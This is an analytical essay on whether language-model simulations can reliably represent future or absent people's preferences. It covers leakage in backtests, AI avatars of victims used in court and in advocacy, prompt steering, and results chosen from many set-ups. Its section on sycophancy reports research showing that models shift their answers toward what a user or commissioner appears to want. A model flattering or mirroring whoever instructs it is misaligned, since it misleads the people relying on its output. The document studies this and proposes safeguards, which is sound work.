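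An earlier project looks more successful at first. Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, trained a model on the answers 68,846 Americans gave to the General Social Survey between 1972 and 2021. The model combined a language model's representation of each question with what it had learned about each respondent and each year. Kim and Lee hid about a tenth of the combinations of question and year and had the model predict the missing answers. They measured how often it ranked a random person who agreed with a statement above a random person who disagreed, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.87 when the hidden year fell between known years and 0.85 when the hidden year came after all the years it had seen for that question.

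However, the model had learned about the respondents from their answers to other questions in the same survey. To make the same kind of prediction for 2075, it would need residents of 2075 to have answered the other questions. Its success depended mostly on information about the respondents and very little on information about the year. When Kim and Lee scrambled the information about years, the score fell only from 0.857 to 0.849, whereas scrambling the respondents cut it to 0.720. On questions that no one had been asked in any year, the model scored 0.70.

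### How the future leaks into the past

Leakage happens when information from after the forecast date reaches the forecaster, and it is difficult to prevent with language models. Pi and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025, so the training text could include news reports and academic papers about the survey the models were predicting. The experiments on simulated ignorance showed that telling a model to forget what it knows is unreliable.

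Information about a withheld answer can also reach the model through related questions. If a survey asks five questions about climate change, a model can predict the answer to the fifth from the other four. Kim and Lee therefore ran a version of their test that removed whole groups of related questions at once.

Officials can cause leakage themselves. Suppose the official adjusts her prompt until the simulated tenants match the 200 real ones, then measures the simulation's accuracy on the same 200. The error will look smaller than it is. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping. When they trained a model on the same houses they later used to correct it, the margins of error came out too narrow. The official should set aside some tenants and not look at their answers until the prompt is final.

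The safest way to test forecasting is to use an open-weight model saved before the survey takes place, because nobody can add later knowledge to that copy without changing it. But language models good enough to be worth testing are only a few years old, so clean tests cover short periods. Longer backtests are possible only with models that were probably trained on text about the outcome, or with historically bounded models.

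### Does the model notice when opinion moves?

A less demanding test is whether a model can follow a change in opinion that people are already reporting. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compares five national polls taken between July and October 2024 with answers that researchers collected from models almost daily during the American presidential campaign. The researchers had asked each model what percentage of voters would say in an exit poll that they viewed Kamala Harris or Donald Trump favourably.

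All nine model versions in the comparison overestimated Harris's popularity. Favourable and unfavourable views of her were nearly equal in the polls, but the typical model estimated the favourable share at about 60%, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo put it above 80%. Errors for Trump were smaller and went in both directions. Web search did not consistently improve the estimates.

The models' figures also changed slowly. Many models gave an identical figure for Harris for days at a time, and GPT-4o gave the same figure for Trump throughout the campaign. Parikh and colleagues suggest that a decade of coverage had fixed how the models represented Trump, while Harris had become a candidate only recently.

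The comparison has flaws. The models predicted an exit poll of voters, whereas some of the polls covered all adults. Some models refused to answer, which may have left the more overconfident ones in the sample. The models are also two years old. Even so, the wording of the question does not easily explain errors of 20 points or more.

Passing such a test would show that a newer model can adjust to reported changes. It would be only weak evidence that the model can predict preferences in 2075, since there will be no news from 2075 when the council votes. Failure would be more informative, because there is little reason to trust a model about the next fifty years if it gives the same answer throughout an election campaign despite having access to the news.

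### Nine centuries of text

Surveys cover a few decades, but Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (*ProgressGym*, 2024) used 38 gigabytes of text from the thirteenth century to the twenty-first to study whether AI systems can learn how moral views change. They worry that systems trained on today's preferences will help entrench today's moral mistakes. They trained a small and a large model for each century, then measured each model's values with 5,104 questions, grouped into 19 dimensions such as attitudes to harm and fairness.

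In one of their challenges, a training method sees the preferences of successive centuries and tries to produce a model close to the values of later ones. The simplest methods just follow the latest preferences. Others extrapolate, and by the formula in the paper, the more ambitious of these extends a straight line:

next = 2 × latest − previous

With the town's wildlife figures, that would be 2 × 40 − 25 = 55%.

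The results were mixed. With reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training on preferences, the straight line scored best, at 29.5 against 23.3 for following. With direct preference optimisation, another standard method, following scored 31.7 against 30.1 for the straight line, the best score overall even though following makes no forecast. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and far from conclusive.

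The more basic problem is that the scores compare simulations with each other. A method succeeds if its model ends up close to the model of a later century. Qiu and colleagues built all of these models by further training Llama 3, which had already been trained on an enormous amount of modern text, and they admit that the models have limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. A method could therefore score well by predicting how Llama 3 imitates the nineteenth century rather than how people's values changed.

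Better historical models would remove part of this objection. The test would then support the idea that moral change follows a learnable pattern across centuries, at least in the mostly English writing that libraries kept. To apply that finding to 2075, the council would still have to assume that the next fifty years will follow the same pattern.

### Testing on other countries

Countries differ in their values, so they can stand in for different times. A researcher could fine-tune a model on survey answers from forty countries and have it predict the answers in twenty others. A sensible baseline would be the average answer in neighbouring countries, or in countries of similar income.

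Success would show that the model can do more than repeat the views of the people in its training data. The council would then need to assume that the residents of 2075 will differ from today's in roughly the way one present-day country differs from another. This may hold for some differences, since a town that will be older, richer or more religious in 2075 can be compared with places that already are. But no present-day country is comparable to a town where most people work alongside machines that do not exist yet.

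The test is also easier than it looks, because a model can have read a great deal about a country without being fine-tuned on its surveys. Iraq has newspapers and has taken part in surveys, yet on many questions the best-scoring model in the 59-country study simulated Iraqis who answered like Americans. Simulations of a place that has left no record would probably be no more accurate.

### Sealing the forecast

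The only direct test is to record the forecast and later compare it with what people say. The council could deposit the simulated answers with an auditor, along with the prompts, a copy of the model and the three pencil forecasts. Later councils would ask residents the same questions in 2031, 2041 and so on, and calculate the skill each time. A child who is six today could contribute answers at twenty-one and again at fifty-five.

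The philosophers William MacAskill and Tyler John have proposed a related idea, retrospective accountability, in which future people judge how well those who acted on their behalf served them. Applied to simulations, it would let residents read the statement a model wrote in their name in 2026 and say whether they recognise themselves in it, as well as tick the same boxes. It might also make today's officials more careful, although those who will have retired by 2041 would have less reason to worry.

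Sealing a forecast until after the vote also keeps it from bringing about the opinions it predicts, but then the forecast can't inform the vote. The council could avoid this problem by sealing forecasts on matters it is not deciding, such as churchgoing or attitudes to immigration, and using the grades to judge the method.

For the wall decision, the council would need to seal two forecasts, one for each policy, and only the forecast for the policy it chose could ever be checked. If the town moves uphill, nobody will find out what people living behind the wall would have thought, so even in 2075 the claim that the council chose the option its residents would like better can be only half tested.

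### Why five years says little about fifty

A simulation can pass a short test and still be badly wrong decades later. For example, it might predict the direction of change correctly but overestimate its speed by 0.3 percentage points a year. After five years it would be off by 1.5 points, which a survey of 1,000 people cannot reliably detect because its margin of error is about 3 points. After fifty years it would be off by 15 points.

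The population also changes. Most of the adults who answer a survey in 2031 are adults now, and the council can interview them. By 2075 most of today's middle-aged and older adults will have died, today's youngest adults will be in their late sixties or older, and everyone under forty-nine will have been born after the vote. A five-year test therefore mostly checks predictions about whether living people change their minds, not the predictions about new people that make up most of a fifty-year forecast.

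Published tests rarely involve predictions far into the future. Kim and Lee group their results by the gap between the hidden year and the nearest year the model had seen, and their longest category is eight years or more.

Long tests are scarce because survey records cover few long periods. The General Social Survey began in 1972, so it covers barely one fifty-year period. Ten successive five-year tests would not make up for this, because they would all fall within the same half century and reflect only that period's unexpected events.

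One fifty-year backtest may be possible. The Roper Center's archive has polls of American opinion going back to 1935. A researcher could have a model trained only on text from before 1930 predict how Americans would answer in 1980, then compare its predictions with the polls. The training data would have to be free of later text, and the data for Talkie, the best-known candidate, still contains some. This would also be a single test in one country, over a period that included a world war and the civil rights movement. But if the model beat the no-change and cohort forecasts over those years, that would be far better evidence that models can predict preferences in 2075 than any result so far.

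### What each test could support

| Claim about the simulation | Test that could support it | What the council must still assume |
|---|---|---|
| It is accurate about today's tenants | Interviews with a random sample, with some answers kept back until the prompt is final | Tenants who refuse an interview think like those who agree |
| It can follow opinion as it changes | Repeated questions compared with polls over several months | Nothing, if the claim is only about reported change |
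| It can predict the next few years | A model saved before the survey, compared with no change, a straight line and cohort replacement | The next few years will resemble the period tested |
| It can represent unfamiliar societies | Predictions for countries left out of its fine-tuning | Distance in time works like distance between countries |
| It has learned how values change over generations | A model of 1930 compared with polls from 1980 | The next fifty years will follow the pattern of an earlier fifty |
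| Residents of 2075 will prefer relocation if the town relocates | A sealed forecast, opened in 2075 | Before the vote, everything |
| Residents of 2075 will be happier with relocation than they would have been with the wall | None, because only one of the two towns will exist | The forecast for the town that was never built is as good as the other |

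## Can a simulation be made to agree with whoever commissions it?

An official who backtests her simulation and seals its forecasts still works for a council, and most of its members may already want to move the town uphill. If 70% of the simulated residents of 2075 favour relocation, the council will welcome the result, which may also be correct. A convenient preference is a simulated preference that matches what the instructor wanted because of the instructor's influence, not because of evidence about the person being simulated. To check for one, the council would have to ask whether the figure would have been different if the instructor had hoped for a different result.

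The official can choose every word in good faith and still get the answer her employer prefers. The unborn and the dead also can't complain, as a tenant could, if the council misreports their views.

### Two voices of the dead

Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in Chandler, Arizona, in November 2021. At the sentencing hearing in May 2025, Pelkey's family played a video that used AI to recreate his face and voice. The likeness addressed Horcasitas, spoke of forgiveness and said that in another life they "probably could have been friends". Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had struggled to decide what to say herself and wrote the script for him instead, Newsday reports.

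ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* reports that Judge Todd Lang said the forgiveness felt "genuine" and reflected the character he had heard about that day. He sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, and KJZZ's *AI video of his victim played during trial* (2026) reports that prosecutors had asked for nine. The judge could compare the video with what nine relatives and friends had already said, but they came from the same circle as the scriptwriter, so they were not an independent check. Even if Pelkey's old messages had shown that he was a forgiving man, they could not have shown that he forgave the person who later killed him.

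The family disclosed how they had made the video, which opened by introducing the speaker as "a version of Chris Pelkey recreated through AI". On appeal, the state and the family argued that the video clearly credited his sister and was no different from other videos at such hearings, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). The Arizona Court of Appeals disagreed, and in September 2026 it upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing hearing, as Bontke (2026) reports in *Arizona appeals court throws out sentence*. The judges wrote that the video showed thoughts "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister", according to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*. They concluded that it had some effect on the length of the sentence. Prosecutors are appealing to the state's Supreme Court.

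It would be unfair to call the forgiveness a convenient preference, since a plea for mercy would be an odd way to seek a longer sentence. Wales told KJZZ that the family's job that day was to humanise her brother. OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025) reports that the family's lawyer expected the video to affect everyone in the room because its message was forgiving. The case shows that a simulated person can influence a decision by being sympathetic, whatever preference they express. The simulated residents of 2075 might likewise win over councillors who don't remember what they said about the wall.

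Horcasitas could challenge the video because it harmed him and he had a lawyer, who argued that he had no meaningful chance to rebut it. Pelkey could not object. If the town uses statements from simulated residents, the person most likely to challenge them is also someone they could harm, such as the owner of a seafront hotel.

In the second case, the avatar gave an opinion about public policy. Joaquin Oliver was 17 when he died in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. On 4 August 2025, which would have been his 25th birthday, the former CNN correspondent Jim Acosta published an interview with an AI likeness of him. Oliver's parents had made the avatar and invited Acosta to be the first journalist to interview it, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Ex-CNN correspondent Jim Acosta interviews AI avatar of deceased Parkland shooting victim*. When Acosta asked how to solve gun violence,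 the avatar called for "stronger gun control laws, mental health support, and community engagement". His parents had founded a gun-control group, Change the Ref, which worked with Acosta on the interview, Fox News reports.

It is hard to tell where that answer came from. The parents used things their son had written, said and posted online, according to Semafor, and The Daily Dot's *Profoundly gross* reports that they also used general information about him. The answer could reflect his own posts, his parents' choice of material or a chatbot's stock phrases. One critic, quoted by The Daily Beast, told Acosta that he was interviewing ChatGPT.

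The avatar's answer matched the parents' campaign, but that alone does not make it a convenient preference. If their son had argued for gun control before he died, the avatar would have been repeating a view he held. His parents could have tested the avatar by withholding some of his posts and checking whether its answers agreed with those posts, though this could not show his opinion of the shooting that killed him. His father told Acosta that he was not trying to bring his son back, and there is no sign of bad faith. Several other families of people killed in mass shootings have used AI to press for gun laws, according to Mediaite's *Dad Hits Back At Critics Slamming Jim Acosta Talk*. But when the people who choose the material also campaign on the subject, an audience can't tell whether the avatar's answers reflect the child's view or the parents'.

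### What the question gives away

Whoever prompts a simulation can also steer it without writing its answers. Suppose the official's prompt begins, "You live behind the ageing wall that the council of 2026 insisted on building." By using "ageing" and "insisted", the official tells the model how the resident should feel.

This kind of steering is common in research. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) audited 576 studies of simulated societies from 350 papers, using six models from different developers to check each study's instructions for unnecessary steering. On average, the models flagged about half of the studies. They sometimes mistook ordinary personality descriptions for steering, so the true share may be lower.

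The audit then reran five of the experiments. One had reported that false news spread among simulated people much as it does among real ones, but its prompt had told them to favour information that fitted their existing beliefs. With that instruction, 56% ended up believing the false story, compared with 33% without it, although the results varied widely between runs.

A prompt can reveal the hoped-for result even if it doesn't ask for it. The six models also correctly inferred each study's aim from its instructions in 65% of cases. In an earlier review of 39 papers, older models did so in about 51%. This suggests that newer models are better at guessing, although the two reviews covered different sets of studies.

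A simulation's result can change when the model recognises the experiment. One of the five experiments tested a theory that groups of three people settle into balanced patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. The original prompt listed who liked whom, and 61% of the groups ended up balanced. When the simulated people had to work out the relationships from conversation, only 34% of the groups did. Adding conversation alone made almost no difference, and the largest drop came when the prompt no longer revealed the theory. But the main pattern in another experiment, on how social networks grow, still appeared after the redesign.

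A prompt can contain unintended cues even if it gives no hint of the desired answer. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) had GPT-4o-mini act as a shopper deciding whether to buy 40 grocery products, each at eleven prices from zero to twice the usual price. They put similar questions to about 1,000 Americans. People bought less as prices rose, but the simulated shoppers bought most at middling prices and less when products were cheaper or more expensive.

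When the researchers raised the price, the model also inferred that the shopper had paid more last time and that rival products cost more. The council could have the same problem. If the official raises the compensation offered to people who relocate, the model may infer that the flood risk is severe, and support for relocation would then rise because of both the money and the inferred risk.

Specifying the missing details did not solve the problem. When the prompt stated a competitor's price, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor, making them far more calculating than real shoppers. Adding personal traits to the prompt made the answers more accurate up to a point, then less accurate.

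Revealing the design worked better. Gui and Toubia told the model that it was an expert predicting a customer's answer, and that the price had been drawn at random from a stated range. Errors fell for every model they tested, by 1% to more than 60%. They revealed how the price varied but not which result they hoped to see, so their finding need not contradict the audit's advice to keep simulated people unaware of the experiment. The official could do the same by saying that the compensation figure is random and leaving out which plan the council prefers. Gui and Toubia's prompt also changed the model's role from customer to forecaster, so some of the improvement may have come from that.

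### Trained to please

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. Much of the evidence goes back to experiments by Sharma and colleagues, which *Sweet Talkers* (2026) summarises. They hinted at the user's beliefs, for instance by stating a preference, questioning the model's first reply or including a wrong answer in the prompt. Even weak hints moved the answers towards agreement. They also found that people often preferred an agreeable reply to a truthful correction in the ratings that developers use for training, so training on those ratings may reward agreement. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that larger model size and further training on instructions often increase sycophancy, while fine-tuning on specially generated examples can reduce it.

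An official who writes "we are exploring how relocation would benefit future residents" has given the model a hint of this kind. The result need not look like flattery. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) distinguishes agreeing with users or flattering them from mirroring their view of the world, which is harder to spot in a simulation. The simulated residents might criticise the council fiercely over the school budget and still accept its assumption that the only open question is when to move. As the paper's title suggests, earlier conversation can increase sycophancy. If the official has spent a month drafting speeches about relocation in the same chatbot account, she should run the simulation somewhere else.

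Playing a role could strengthen or weaken the tendency to agree, depending on the character. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tests this with 275 personas and 4,950 prompts in which a user states an opinion and asks the model to agree. It scores each reply 1 for agreement, 0 for disagreement and 0.5 for something in between, then compares each persona's score with that of the same model as an ordinary assistant. The official could borrow this design by telling half of her simulated residents that the wall is the only sensible plan, telling the other half the same about relocation, and asking both groups whether they agree. If 80% of each half agree, the answers are very weak evidence of support for the wall.

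A model may change its answer for reasons other than flattery. *BASIL* (2025) points out that a prompt meant to get the model to agree may also contain real evidence, in which case changing the answer is reasonable. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) examines another explanation, that how much models conform depends on how uncertain they are. If uncertainty does make models conform more, a simulation of people in 2075 would be especially easy to sway, since its questions have no known answers.

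Most of this research concerns users who state opinions or ask for advice. It does not measure how much the wishes of the person giving instructions affect the simulated views of a third person, though the same training shapes both kinds of answer.

### Twenty set-ups and one report

An official with a perfectly neutral model could still produce a convenient preference by running it several times. Suppose she can think of twenty reasonable set-ups, with different models, wordings and amounts of detail about each resident. Each has an independent 20% chance of producing a majority for relocation. The chance that a single set-up does not produce one is 0.8, so the chance that at least one of the twenty does is

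1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.99

She would not need to run them all. If she ran them one at a time and stopped when a result looked sensible to her, she would run about five on average. She might honestly believe that the first four had gone wrong.

Real set-ups are not independent, because they usually share a model and much of their wording. If the twenty set-ups behave like five independent ones, the chance of at least one favourable result is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If they all give the same result, it is 20%. The true figure will lie between 20% and 99%, and the official can raise it by making her set-ups more varied.

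Selection also exaggerates the size of the majority. Suppose support for relocation averages 43% across set-ups and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points. Each set-up then has about a one-in-five chance of exceeding 50%, as before. The highest of twenty results will average about 58%, so the council would read about a comfortable majority although the typical set-up showed minority support.

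Set-ups that researchers could defend do differ this much. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) simulated 85 real people's answers to two questionnaires. One measured the belief that people get what they deserve, and the other compared gut feelings about Black and White Americans. Cummins created 252 set-ups by varying the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the demographic detail in the prompt and the way the questions were grouped.

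| Source of the answers | Correlation between the two questionnaires |
|---|---|
| The 85 real people | 0.26 |
| All usable set-ups | −0.40 to 0.78 |
| One GPT-3.5 set-up, temperature 0.5 | 0.00 |
| The same set-up, temperature 1 | 0.24 |
| The same set-up, temperature 1.5 | −0.18 |

Depending on the result they wanted to report, a researcher could have found a set-up that showed a strong link between the two attitudes, no link or a negative one. But the sample had only 85 real people, so the real correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.05 and 0.45. When Cummins split these people into random halves, the halves differed from each other almost as much as the simulations differed from one of them. Interviewing more people would reduce the difference between halves but would not correct a bad set-up.

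Cummins repeated one of the original silicon-sampling tests by Argyle and colleagues with 66 different set-ups, using 500 of the survey's respondents. The test compares the associations between answers to different questions among real people with those among simulated people. Cummins calculated a correlation of 0.72 between the two sets of associations for the original study's simulated answers. Across the 53 set-ups that produced enough usable answers, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

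Cummins was not trying to please a sponsor and could use people's real answers to see which set-ups were wrong, but the official has no real answers for 2075. Companies including Ipsos, Qualtrics and Toluna already sell synthetic respondents, as Cummins notes, and a supplier that wants repeat business has some incentive to choose set-ups whose results its clients find plausible.

### Safeguards, and who has tried them

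| Safeguard | What the council would do | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the goal | Leave the council's preferred plan out of the prompt | Yes, in simulated societies |
| Swap the commissioner | Run the same prompt under different sponsors' names | Apparently only in a neighbouring field, with AI judges |
| Invite rival prompts | Let supporters and opponents of the wall each write one | Apparently not |
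| Register prompts | Deposit the prompts and the planned analysis before the first run | In part |
| Publish every run | Report all twenty results, including the odd ones | Yes, in research on silicon samples |

Hiding the goal takes little effort, but the results for simulated societies suggest that deleting the name of the preferred plan isn't enough. The official could give the finished prompt to several models, ask them which plan its author favours, and rewrite it until their answers are no better than chance.

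*Faithful or Fabricated* (2026) describes a design that the council could adapt to test the effect of swapping the commissioner. A model judges two summaries of the same document, one by a language model and one by older software. Only the labels showing who wrote the summaries change, so if the ranking changes with the labels, the labels caused it. The labels may be missing, correct, swapped or replaced by an impressive badge that carries no information. In a last condition, the judge sees the swapped labels and then the correct ones.

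For the town, the official could run the prompt with no sponsor named, then name as sponsor the council, a construction firm that wants to build the wall, and an invented research institute, each in a separate run. Suppose support for relocation is 70% when the council is the sponsor and 40% when the construction firm is. With a hundred simulated residents in each run, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 13 points, so the sponsor's name has evidently changed the result. The model might have shifted its answers toward what the sponsor wanted, or it might have inferred from the name that the wall was sound. To limit such inferences, the official should give the model the same engineering facts in every run.

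Rival prompts would restore some of the protection Horcasitas had in court, where someone with opposing interests could respond. Suppose the prompt written by the wall's supporters yields 35% support for relocation and their opponents' prompt yields 75%. The 40-point gap is a rough measure of how much the wording can change the result. If both prompts had produced clear majorities for relocation, the council could reasonably take that more seriously. The closest published experiments are in *The PIMMUR Principles*, where the researchers wrote the opposing instructions themselves. When they reran the false-news experiment, the neutral prompt gave results closer to those of the reversed instruction than to those of the original. The original prompt had seemed ordinary but was partisan, and comparing it with its opposite helped to show this.

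Registering prompts in advance matters most when their wording looks harmless. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia found that labelling the ends of the left-right scale in their prompts changed between 20% and 28% of the simulated policy choices. In Chile, the labels changed the correlation between real and simulated left-right divisions from −0.44 to 0.41. Either version of the prompt would have been easy to defend. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia fixed the design of their main experiment before generating its answers, but report that they chose the models and added the labels after seeing earlier results. Gui and Toubia registered their survey of real shoppers in advance, and Cummins recommends that researchers also register their set-ups for simulations.

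Cummins also recommends choosing a set-up with one half of the real answers and testing it on the other half, and tried this on both studies. It worked fairly well on the larger one, where the chosen set-up scored 0.88 on the first half and 0.80 on the second. On the smaller one, the chosen set-up matched the first half almost perfectly, but on the second half it gave a correlation of −0.02 when the real figure was 0.36. The council's 200 tenants may be too few for this method.

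Cummins plotted the results of all the usable set-ups, from lowest to highest, so readers could compare the chosen one with the rest. A council that did the same with the twenty set-ups would see an average of 43% and one result near 58%. But the official could still try prompts privately and register only those that worked. It would be safer for an auditor to hold the registered prompts and run them.

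### A lean that every run shares

None of these safeguards would reveal a bias that the developer had built into the model, because the bias would affect both the council's prompts and its opponents'. Fulay and colleagues found that fictional voters drifted towards models' default positions, which may be one example of such a bias.

A developer's choices can also determine whose answers are included. Some of the models that Cummins tested refused to predict a respondent's gender, age or race. Across the 66 set-ups, the number of respondents with a complete set of simulated answers ranged from none to all 500. If a model refused to answer as tenants of a particular ethnic background, the published percentages would leave them out with no indication that they were missing.

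Models from different developers can also classify the same text differently. In the audit of simulated societies, GPT-5.6 Terra classified 72% of the studies as containing unnecessary steering, while Gemini 3.7 Flash classified 27% that way. Gemini agreed least with the human checkers, and the task was to assess prompts rather than simulate people. Still, a council that had used only one of these models would not have known how much the result depended on its choice of supplier.

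The council should therefore run its registered prompts on models from several developers. If three models estimate support for relocation at 43%, 58% and 71%, the council will know that the choice of model matters. If all three give 58%, they may be right, or they may share a bias because they learned from much of the same text. A few interviews would help the council find out which is true for today's tenants, but it cannot interview the residents of 2075.

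## What do conversations with a simulated future self do to present choices?

The town's councillor is thirty today and will be seventy-nine in 2075. A model can already write statements in the name of her older self, and unlike a resident who has not been born, she will one day be able to read them and object. Several research groups have built chatbots that play a person's older self. The researchers want to help young adults feel and choose differently now, so they have measured how the chatbots affect users but have barely tested whether the simulated older selves are accurate.

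The work builds on future self-continuity, which is how connected and similar a person feels to her future self. Someone who thinks of her sixty-year-old self as a stranger has less reason to save for retirement. In 2009, Hal Hershfield and colleagues linked stronger future self-continuity to greater saving. Two years later, he and other colleagues showed people computer-aged versions of their own faces in virtual reality, and they became more willing to wait for a larger sum of money.

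*Future You* (Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, 2024) summarises research in which bank customers who saw pictures of their older selves were 16% more likely to pay into a retirement account. If 100 in every 1,000 customers would have paid in anyway, the pictures would have added about 16. Other researchers asked people to write letters to and from their older selves, which is free but depends on how well each person can imagine the future.

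### An older self built from a questionnaire

Pataranutaporn and colleagues built a system meant to spare people that effort. It first asks for a user's age, home, most important people, proudest moment and lowest point. It then asks what career, finances, family and daily life the user would like at sixty. The user uploads a photograph, and image software adds wrinkles and white hair.

The system puts the answers into a template that describes the user at sixty as "a successful" member of the profession they named who has completed a life's project. GPT-3.5 then expands each answer into memories. For a user who hoped to teach biology in Boston, it produced a story about helping a struggling student pass. Hidden instructions make the chatbot send a few messages before the user types anything. In these messages, it has to start a sentence with "when I was your age", tell "the happiest stories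 about your family", and mention that the future might differ from what the user expects.

This older self's memories therefore all come from what the user had lived through or hoped for, or from GPT-3.5's elaboration of it. Hershfield co-authored this study and two of its successors.

### Feeling closer to sixty

To test the system, Pataranutaporn and colleagues recruited 400 people aged 18 to 30 and kept 344 after removing those who failed attention checks or had technical trouble. Some talked to a simulation of their older self for 10 to 30 minutes. The others talked to an ordinary chatbot, filled in the life questionnaire without chatting, or only answered the surveys before and after. The table shows average changes on seven-point scales.

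| Group | People | Anxiety | Future self-continuity | Concern for future consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older self | 73 | −0.68 | +0.42 | −0.01 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 103 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.09 |
| Questionnaire only | 76 | −0.04 | +0.22 | +0.19 |
| Surveys only | 92 | +0.21 | 0.00 | +0.04 |

Talking to the older self had a large effect on future self-continuity, raising it by about 0.8 standard deviations compared with the surveys alone. But people who only filled in the questionnaire got about half that gain, and compared with them the effect was about 0.3 standard deviations. Anxiety fell more with the older self than with the ordinary chatbot, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The differences in the last column are small enough to be chance. Optimism, self-esteem and self-reflection did not improve significantly either.

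The groups also ended up very uneven. If more people dropped out of the older-self group because the software failed or the conversation annoyed them, the results would overstate the system's benefits. The researchers took their last measurement just after the chat, so nobody knows whether participants were still less anxious the next morning.

Albrecht, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of presenting the older self in a successor to *Future You* with the same title. They assigned 92 Americans aged 18 to 40 to a text chat, a clone of their own voice, a talking avatar with their aged face, or a neutral voice assistant as the control. Each group had only 23 people, and the conversations lasted about seven to ten minutes. (This Albrecht is not the one behind the refugee avatars.)

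After adjustment for starting scores, future self-continuity was 0.76 points higher with the voice than with the control, 0.74 higher with the avatar and 0.60 higher with text. The three formats did not differ significantly. A text chat may therefore raise self-continuity nearly as much as an animated face, although a modest difference could easily go undetected in groups of 23.

The abstract also claims gains in emotional well-being and motivation compared with the control, but the adjusted comparison found no improvement in hope, anxiety, energy or motivation. The claim seems to come from comparing each group's scores before and after the task. Hope rose by about a third of a point in each of the three groups, but people often feel somewhat better after any pleasant task, which is why the study had a control group.

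Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Letters from Future Self*, followed people for longer, though only for a week. Their 36 participants, all exploring careers and recruited at a South Korean university, wrote a letter to themselves three years in the future. Twelve then wrote the reply themselves, twelve received one from GPT-4o, and twelve chatted with a model playing their future self.

People found the model's letters the most absorbing, rating their immersion at 6.5 out of 7, compared with 5.4 for writing the reply and 4.5 for the chat. The three groups did about equally well on everything the exercise was supposed to improve. Future self-continuity rose from 5.19 to 5.69 across all groups and fell back to 5.33 a week later, while career stress stayed lower and career goals stayed clearer. Every group did some version of the exercise, so those lasting improvements could partly reflect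 a good week or the researchers' attention. With twelve people per group, the study could also have missed a real advantage for any of the methods.

### Choosing differently

In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 to name a real decision they expected to make within the next year, such as whether to go to law school or medical school. Participants gave two options and said which way they were leaning. Then they talked for seven to ten minutes with avatars of themselves thirty years older, each of whom had taken one of the paths. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the avatars' memories.

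One group met only the older self who had chosen option A, and another met only the one who had chosen option B. A third group met both. A fourth met both and also an older self who had taken a path the participant had not listed, such as a professor of bioengineering for someone who liked teaching and was choosing between medicine and engineering. The control group thought the decision over in their usual way.

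| Older selves shown | Change counted | With avatars | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Moved to A | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| B | Moved to B | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| A and B | Moved to either | 34.2% | 10.8% |
| A, B and the model's suggestion | Chose an unlisted option | 20.0% | 2.7% |

The first two results fall short of the usual threshold for significance, although the abstract describes them as significant. The first compares seven people out of 38 with three out of 37. The other two results pass the threshold, but the last compares only eight people with one.

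That last comparison is also less impressive than it looks, because the model suggested a specific new career to one group while the control group had to think of one unaided. A card reading "professor of bioengineering" might have persuaded just as many people, but the study had no group that received one. In Science News' *Struggling with a hard life choice?*, the decision scientist Simon van Baal points out that companies can lure people to worse options because those options are shiny and new. He would also have liked the control group to talk to a living person, as people facing a hard decision usually do.

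The study measured only what people said they would choose. Those who changed their minds reported weaker intentions to follow through than those who did not. Since the decisions were due within a year, a short follow-up email could show what participants actually did.

People's feelings toward their future selves and their choices did not change together in these experiments. In the first *Future You* study, people felt closer to their older selves but gave no more thought to future consequences. In the life-paths study, future self-continuity rose in every group, including the one that met no avatar, and it did not rise significantly more for people who met one. However, more of the people who met an avatar changed their stated choice. So the avatars may have changed minds by offering arguments or a new option, rather than through the expected increase in future self-continuity.

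### Six months later

*Stimulating Future-Oriented Thinking and Goal-Achievement Through the Future Self Using Virtual Reality* (van Gelder, Tettero and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest follow-up, from a trial that does not appear to have used a language model. The trial assigned 321 first-year students in the Netherlands to one of three groups, all of which set personal goals. One group also used a phone app for three weeks to interact with an avatar of themselves ten years older. Another had three virtual-reality sessions in which they asked questions as themselves and then answered as their older self.

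Both programmes made the older self feel more vivid and more connected, by 0.35 to 0.49 standard deviations. Part of that gain faded over the next six months. The programmes had no significant effect on impulsivity, self-defeating behaviour such as missing classes, or academic results, which came from university records rather than students' own reports.

The virtual-reality group achieved more of its weekly goals, with a large effect of 0.88 standard deviations. However, a researcher helped these students set their goals, while the others set theirs alone, so this help might explain the difference.

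This weakens the case that a stronger connection to the future leads to better behaviour, but doesn't settle it. Most of the students were studying education or psychology and may have had few bad habits to lose. A model that can discuss a particular student's problems might do better than a fixed programme, but studies using such models have followed participants for a week at most.

### Accurate or merely persuasive

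Albrecht and colleagues found that people who rated their conversation as more persuasive gained more future self-continuity (correlation 0.39), as did people who rated it as more realistic (0.35). Neither rating measures accuracy, because a 25-year-old cannot know what she will be like at 55. One of Jeon and colleagues' participants was "blown away by how realistic the letter felt", which shows that GPT-4o had imitated the participant's present style well.

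Some of the evidence comes from simulated participants rather than people. Albrecht and colleagues had language models talk to five simulated participants and had GPT-4 score the conversations. They report that Claude 4 improved on ChatGPT-3.5 by 40.8% across measures such as trust and connection to the future self.
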